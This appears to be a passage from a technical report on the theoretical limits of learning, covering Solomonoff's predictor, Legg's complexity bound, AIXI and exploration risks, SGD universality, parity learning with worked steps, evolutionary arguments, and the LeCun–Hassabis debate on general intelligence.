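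In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), Guerzhoy responds to the original octopus argument by pointing to the role of inductive bias. Many explanations fit the messages on the cable, but a learner that prefers simple ones may arrive at a model of the world that produced them. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while a program that adds takes a few lines. A learner that prefers short descriptions would choose the program and also get unseen sums right.

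No bias of this kind can settle a question when the text is perfectly symmetrical between the possible answers. If every statement would be equally plausible with "left" and "right" swapped throughout, two mirror-image worlds explain the messages equally simply. Knowing that most people are right-handed breaks the symmetry between the words, but it still doesn't show the octopus which side is which. This matters for a robot that has to turn left, but not for a conversation about handedness. Bender and Koller accept that pictures, or code together with its expected outputs, could supply the missing connection. Many current models learn from such data, so a theorem about text alone does not cover them.

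## What can be established about all possible ways of learning?

Some theorems guarantee success in every environment a computer could simulate, and others show that one standard training method can learn whatever any efficient learner can. Their assumptions are so weak that real environments probably satisfy them. Whether the theorems transfer therefore depends on how informative their conclusions are.

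### Solomonoff's predictor

The most general positive result concerns Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor from the 1960s. The predictor, described in section 8, averages the predictions of all programs, weighting a program of L bits by about 2^(−L).

If the environment has no randomness, a short argument bounds the number of mistakes. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Because of this program's weight, the predictor always gives a probability of at least 2^(−K) to everything that has appeared so far. This probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit that actually came. Now suppose that somebody always guesses the bit that the predictor considers more likely. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the product. The product can halve only K times before it reaches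 2^(−K), so

number of mistakes ≤ K,

however long the sequence gets. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound for the probabilities themselves: the total probability that the predictor gives to wrong bits is at most K ln 2. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693. For random environments, the corresponding bound is the one on squared errors in section 8.

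The only assumption is that some program generates the environment, with or without coin flips. But no program can compute the predictor. A computer can keep running more programs for longer and add the weight of each one whose output matches the data, but it can never rule out that a program still running will produce a match later. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) classifies the predictions as *limit computable*, meaning that successive approximations converge to the right value, although nobody can tell how close the current one is.

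The bound also depends on the programming language used to define K. If translating from one language to another takes a 100,000-bit program, K can be up to 100,000 larger in the second language. That doesn't matter for an infinite sequence, but a limit of 100,000 mistakes rules out nothing for a learner that will see only 50,000 bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore describes the theorem as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

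The bound also doesn't account for running time. Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator almost perfectly, which no efficient learner can do.

### What an approximation loses

Real learners can only approximate such an ideal. A network trained to minimise log loss on data from many environments moves towards an average of them, weighted by how common each was in training. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the guarantee holds if the network only comes close to this average. They measure the gap by η, the expected extra log loss in bits over a whole sequence drawn from the training mixture.

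For an environment with prior weight w, the exact average has a total squared error of order log(1/w). The approximation can add an error of order η/w. With w = 2^(−30) and η = 0.001, the first term is 30 and the second is more than a million. Li and Teng prove that errors of this size occur in infinitely many environments for some approximations.

Suppose a certain opening has a probability of one in a billion under the training mixture. A network could replace its next million predictions after that opening with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of log loss, so the expected loss rises by at most a million divided by a billion, or 0.001 bits. But in an environment that always begins this way, the network makes all million bad predictions.

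If environments occur in use as often as they did in training, the average additional error is only of order η. For moderate shifts, where no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, Li and Teng's error bound is of order log C + Cη. They see this as a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks, and as an explanation of why a model can do well on benchmarks but badly in unusual situations. The theorem makes that explanation possible, but it does not show that trained language models fail in this way.

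The guarantee is also weaker if only part of the data is predictable. For example, in a sequence where every bit appears twice, the second copy is always predictable, but the first copies may follow no computable process. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) show that for some patterns of this kind, the total error on the predictable bits has no finite limit. The sum of squared errors has a finite limit, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, instead of in proportion to it.

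### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that no short, computable program can learn to predict everything reasonably simple. This holds even if the program has unlimited data and computing time and only has to stop making mistakes eventually.

For any computable predictor p, a second program can run p on the sequence so far, output the opposite of p's prediction, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, and p gets every bit of it wrong. The second program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. A predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence, so it must be uncomputable.

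About n bits are also enough. Legg's construction needs one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce an infinite sequence. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until that many are still producing output, then follows one that agrees with the data. For n = 1,000, the number takes about 1,021 bits to write down. So a short and powerful predictor exists, but no general procedure can calculate the number it needs, and running about 2^1,000 programs would be impossible anyway.

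The need for high complexity is not a serious obstacle for trained networks. Legg's limit applies to the predictor at the start of the new sequence, including everything it has already learned. A short training program cannot be a powerful predictor in his sense, but a network with many billions of bits of parameters can be, because it may have taken most of its complexity from its training data. A predictor can also be simpler than the sequences it predicts. For example, a program that detects repetition eventually predicts any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a billion random bits long. The limit comes from sequences designed to contradict a particular predictor, which are as artificial as the functions in section 8 that contradict every language model on a list.

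Legg also finds a limit on what mathematicians can prove about predictors. A proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n would also prove that the predictor's own complexity is at least about n. By a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, any fixed system of axioms can prove such lower bounds only up to some limit. Predictors more powerful than that exist, but nobody can prove within that system how powerful they are.

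### Agents and irreversible mistakes

Universal guarantees are much weaker for agents than for predictors because an agent may not be able to recover from a mistake. A program that mislabels a seabass can do better on the next picture, but a robot that drives over a weir to test the current may not get a second attempt.

Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's average with planning in an ideal agent called AIXI, which always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all computable environments. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of other actions. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops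 exploring.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the choice of programming language can keep an agent from correcting a false belief. They choose a language that gives a very large weight to the hypothesis that the environment is normal as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but that any departure leads to zero reward forever. With their parameter set to 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of about 99%. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 0.0099, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. Experience cannot correct the belief, because the false hypothesis predicts exactly what the agent sees while it follows the policy.

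In a task that rewards correct predictions, the policy might get only every third bit right, and the agent would follow it and do worse than random guessing. Yet translating ordinary programs into this language takes only seven additional bits. The change of language would raise the limit on mistakes by seven for Solomonoff's predictor, but it can deprive an agent of nearly all the achievable reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of language.

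Lattimore and Hutter prove that more exploration, the remedy *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends, has limits. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and "down" gives none. An agent that becomes optimal here must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. In a second environment, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never finds this out, because the two environments look identical until it completes such a run. The proof covers deterministic agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an uncomputable agent that avoids the problem by exploring at random with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

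A guarantee of optimality is also weaker than it sounds. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent trapped in a hopeless state counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from there. Once the robot has gone over the weir, doing nothing is optimal, so the guarantee still holds even though it is now worthless.

Worse, the exploration that the guarantee requires makes such an accident likely. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that no course of action brings almost maximal reward forever. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment then has to keep trying everything, since an untested sequence of actions might always turn out to be better. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.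 Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Cohen and colleagues warn that a method designed for such environments may fail catastrophically in a real one. Their agent leaves exploration to a mentor. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. Matching a mentor is a more modest aim than optimality, but an agent can pursue it without trying everything.

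### A network that can imitate any efficient learner

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn any family of functions that some algorithm learns efficiently from examples. For each such family, there is a neural network of polynomial size that SGD trains to practically the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The starting weights must not depend on the particular function to be learned, because the claim would be trivial if one could build the answer into the network.

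The theorem holds when each training step uses a single example. It fails when each step averages the gradient over a large enough number of examples and the result is slightly noisy. As explained in section 3, these noisy averages contain almost no information about functions such as large parities, while a single example keeps all of its information.

Abbe and Sandon conclude that nobody can prove negative results about deep learning in general without further constraints. If any efficient learner can learn a task, SGD can learn it on some network. A proof that deep learning fails at a task therefore requires either added constraints, such as random starting weights or large batches, or a proof that the task is hard for every algorithm.

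The theorem is little help to someone who wants to train a network, because the special starting weights make the network emulate the efficient algorithm. Whoever builds the network must therefore already know that algorithm, and could run it directly.

Instead of choosing an algorithm, a learner could try all of them. Suppose that a good learning program has 1,000 bits. The learner could run every program of that length and compare the results on held-out examples, as in the cross-validation in section 2. By the formula given there, a million examples are enough to choose among 2^1,000 methods with an expected loss of less than 3 percentage points. But the learner would have to run about 10^301 programs. Like Solomonoff's predictor, this universal method needs few examples but an impossible amount of computation.

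### Hard by one route, easy by another

Most hardness results in this report apply to learners that see only inputs and final answers. The same function can be much easier to learn from other data, as parity shows.

Suppose a learner must find a hidden subset of 25 positions from examples of 50 random bits, and each example also shows the running total, modulo 2, as the bits in those positions are added one at a time. Each new total depends only on the previous total and one more bit. To find that bit, the learner can test all 50 positions and keep the one that always explains the change. A wrong position matches the change only half the time, so about 20 examples are usually enough. Over all 25 steps, the learner tests 1,250 possibilities, compared with about 1.3 × 10^14 subsets of size 25.

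The method also tolerates noise. If 10% of the recorded totals are wrong, the right position still matches the change 82% of the time, while each of the others matches it 50% of the time. When only the final answers are available, the same noise makes Gaussian elimination fail.

Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua (2022) proved that gradient descent can train a recurrent network to compute parities efficiently if the data include such intermediate results. Eran Malach (2023) showed that, with suitable intermediate steps in the training data, even a very simple next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Nirmit Joshi, Nathan Srebro and co-authors (2025) studied models that produce their working by applying a single rule repeatedly. They found a simple class of rules that can express any computation and is tractable to learn when the steps are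 visible. The number of examples need not grow with the number of steps.

These results are consistent with the cryptographic ones because the learner here sees the intermediate steps. An efficient learner for every such function that didn't see the steps would break secure ciphers. Eve, the eavesdropper in section 3, sees only messages and their coded versions. Showing her the intermediate results of the decoding would give away the key, and real attackers try to recover such results, for example from a chip's power consumption.

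A learner that can choose its inputs can also find a hidden parity by asking for the labels of 50 inputs, each with a different single bit set to 1. Each label shows whether that bit's position belongs to the subset.

A theorem about learning from input-output pairs therefore does not determine what a learner can do with worked solutions or experiments. This matters for language models because human writing contains many proofs, calculations and commented programs. But somebody has to produce worked solutions, and none exist for problems that nobody can solve yet. A model must also generate the steps itself when it is used. If each of 25 steps is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, all 25 are right only about 78% of the time.

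### What brains and evolution show

People often answer claims of impossibility by pointing out that human brains exist, so some physical process can produce human abilities. This is a good argument against the claim that no physical process could, but it is much weaker evidence about the resources needed to produce those abilities again.

We know from the adult brain that human abilities can run on very little power, and from child development that about twenty years of experience are enough for a learner with the right starting point. The human genome has about 6 billion bits, so the inherited part of that starting point has a fairly short description, at least for a cell that can read it. But a short description may still be hard to find, as a cipher's key can be, and it was evolution that searched for this one.

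The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that evolution puts an upper limit on how hard it can be to devise the necessary algorithms, since mutation and selection produced them without any understanding. One reply objects that evolution had an unimaginably large amount of physical computation. The author answers that a few billion years of wasteful trial and error on one planet is not so vast, and that engineers need far less trial and error.

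William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that about 1.7 × 10^30 new microbial cells arise each year, which would give about 10^40 cells over four billion years. That many blind guesses could find a particular string of about 133 bits, so evolution cannot have found a genome of billions of bits that way. It succeeded because many small changes were useful on their own, which is evidence that the problem has a structure that gradual search can exploit. Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations, 10^14 times as many as a training run of 10^27 operations. This estimate is very uncertain, and it is not a minimum for engineers, who may find a method that needs less computation.

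Guerzhoy's argument from section 4 is stronger. He argues that a physicalist who considers the evolution of human language intractable must accept either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He prefers to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of experts do.

Guerzhoy himself mentions a selection effect as a possible answer to this problem. Only beings with language can ask how language arose, so they will always find that it did, however rare that is. If it arose on one planet in 10^20 and the universe had 10^22 planets, about 100 planets would have speakers. Our own existence therefore hardly helps us tell a probability of 10^(−20) from one of 1/2. In such a universe, language is unlikely to arise on any one planet but is expected to arise somewhere, so accepting such an unlikely event is less of a sacrifice than Guerzhoy suggests. But 10^22 planets are too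 few to make a probability of 10^(−90) plausible, which would require a much larger universe.

Evidence from other species is less affected by this selection. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that crows and octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from us. Humans could have existed without intelligent crows or octopuses, so their intelligence is some evidence that evolution reaches that level fairly easily. This evidence does not extend to language, which as far as we know evolved only once.

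The dilemma weakens further because evolution, which had a large but finite number of attempts, only had to solve a problem of one size. Even if the number of attempts needed doubles with every additional bit, a search finishes within 10^40 attempts if the problem has at most 133 bits. So P may differ from NP without anything miraculous having happened on Earth. Guerzhoy's argument does require anyone who claims that human-level language is intractable for machines to explain why the same reasoning would not have ruled out evolution.

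### What a sceptical argument would have to prove

Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they imply. The table lists his five categories with some of his examples, and what proving each claim would require.

| Claim about human-level language | What a proof would have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program of any kind can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
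| Intractable | The computation grows too fast, in the cases that people actually handle | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action leaves unchanged |
| Unlearnable | A program exists, but feasible data will not lead a learner to it | The Ingenia theorem |
| Unrepresentable | No setting of the model's parameters produces it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
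| Category error | Language is not a computational process at all | Bender and Koller's claim that text alone cannot teach meaning |

Guerzhoy also distinguishes claims that something *is* uncomputable or intractable from claims that it *may* be, because only the first kind needs a proof. Fodor's argument is of the second kind, since he does not claim that people always solve the frame problem exactly.

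Limits on what a specified model can represent are the easiest to prove. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, so it cannot add numbers so long that their first digits fall outside that window. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute certain functions. For example, it cannot compute whether two bits are equal, because no straight line separates the equal cases from the unequal ones. But one extra layer removes this limit, and large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions. A limit proved for n-gram models therefore needs a separate proof for transformers.

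For this reason, Guerzhoy finds that many arguments are about learnability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2022 that human-level intelligence needs a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next. A large network could represent one, so his claim must be that training on text will not produce it.

Guerzhoy's definition of this category mentions only "feasible amounts of data", which is too narrow. The Ingenia theorem belongs in the category, but it concerns computation, and large parities are hard to learn even from more than enough examples. Learning can also fail because two different worlds would produce the same data, as with "left" and "right" in section 8, and then neither more data of the same kind nor more computation would help. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) treats indistinguishability as a separate category.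 Someone who claims that a world model is unlearnable from text should therefore specify whether the text lacks the information, contains too little of it, or contains it in a form that no efficient learner can extract. Adding video could supply missing information, and adding worked steps might make the information easier to extract.

A claim of category error is different because no performance could refute it. For example, a machine that talks exactly like a person would not refute the claim that a machine's sentences have no meaning, whatever the sentences are. Such a claim may be right, but it can't be used to predict what a machine will fail to do.

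### General or universal?

These distinctions help clarify a public disagreement in December 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He argued, for example, that people are bad at chess because they cannot remember enough of the possible continuations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He accepted that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent, but maintained that, with enough data, a general architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory". He called brains and current AI models approximate Turing machines.

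If Hassabis's claim means that one computable system can learn to predict every computable sequence, Legg's theorem shows that it is false, even for a system with unlimited time, memory and data. If it means that for every computable sequence some program for the architecture can learn it, the claim is true but trivial, because the program may already contain the sequence. A Turing machine can run any program, but it can't necessarily find the right one from data.

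A more useful claim lies between the two and applies when the possible rules are programs with a fixed limit on length and running time. A learner with enough computing time can try them all, and by the formula in section 1 the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the length limit. This result is general, but the time needed to try every program grows exponentially with that limit, as in the search for the 128-bit key in section 3.

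Every finite system can learn only a tiny share of all possible problems, so LeCun is right that this holds for humans, but it doesn't show that humans are specialised in any interesting sense. A typical labelling of all 300-bit inputs would take about 10^90 bits to write down, more than anything could store. Nearly all possible problems are arbitrary tables like this, which no one would want to learn. Counting them all equally repeats the uniform averaging of section 2.

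Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead gave simpler environments more weight, defining intelligence as an agent's weighted average reward over all computable environments. But Leike and Hutter show that the ranking of agents depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. With some languages, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. So there is no neutral list of environments for deciding whether humans are general. LeCun and Hassabis could agree on every theorem and still disagree about which environments should count.

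LeCun's follow-up paper with researchers at Columbia University, New York University and the company Distyl comes closer to specifying them. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the paper argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) either require true generality, which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out, or cover only human abilities, which are not general. It proposes a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and fill gaps in human skills. Researchers would judge it by how quickly and reliably it learns new abilities.

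This goal is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because "anything important" limits the family of tasks. Hassabis's idea of generality also limits it, once he accepts specialisation around the data being learned, so the two positions differ less than the exchange suggests. Making either position testable would require naming the tasks and specifying how much data and computation the system may use for each. How fast a system adapts also depends on its prior knowledge, since a model that has already been trained on a task appears to learn it at once.

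The same paper also claims that when models produce text one token at a time, their errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length". If every token has an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, and later tokens can never repair the damage, only 37% of 100-token answers are right, and about 0.004% of 1,000-token answers. The arithmetic is correct, but it sets a general limit only if both assumptions hold for trained models. Many tokens can vary without harming the answer, a model may correct a mistake in its working, and an outside program can sometimes check the result. The rate of uncorrected errors also depends on the model and the task. If the chance per token were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, 99.9% of 1,000-token answers would be right.
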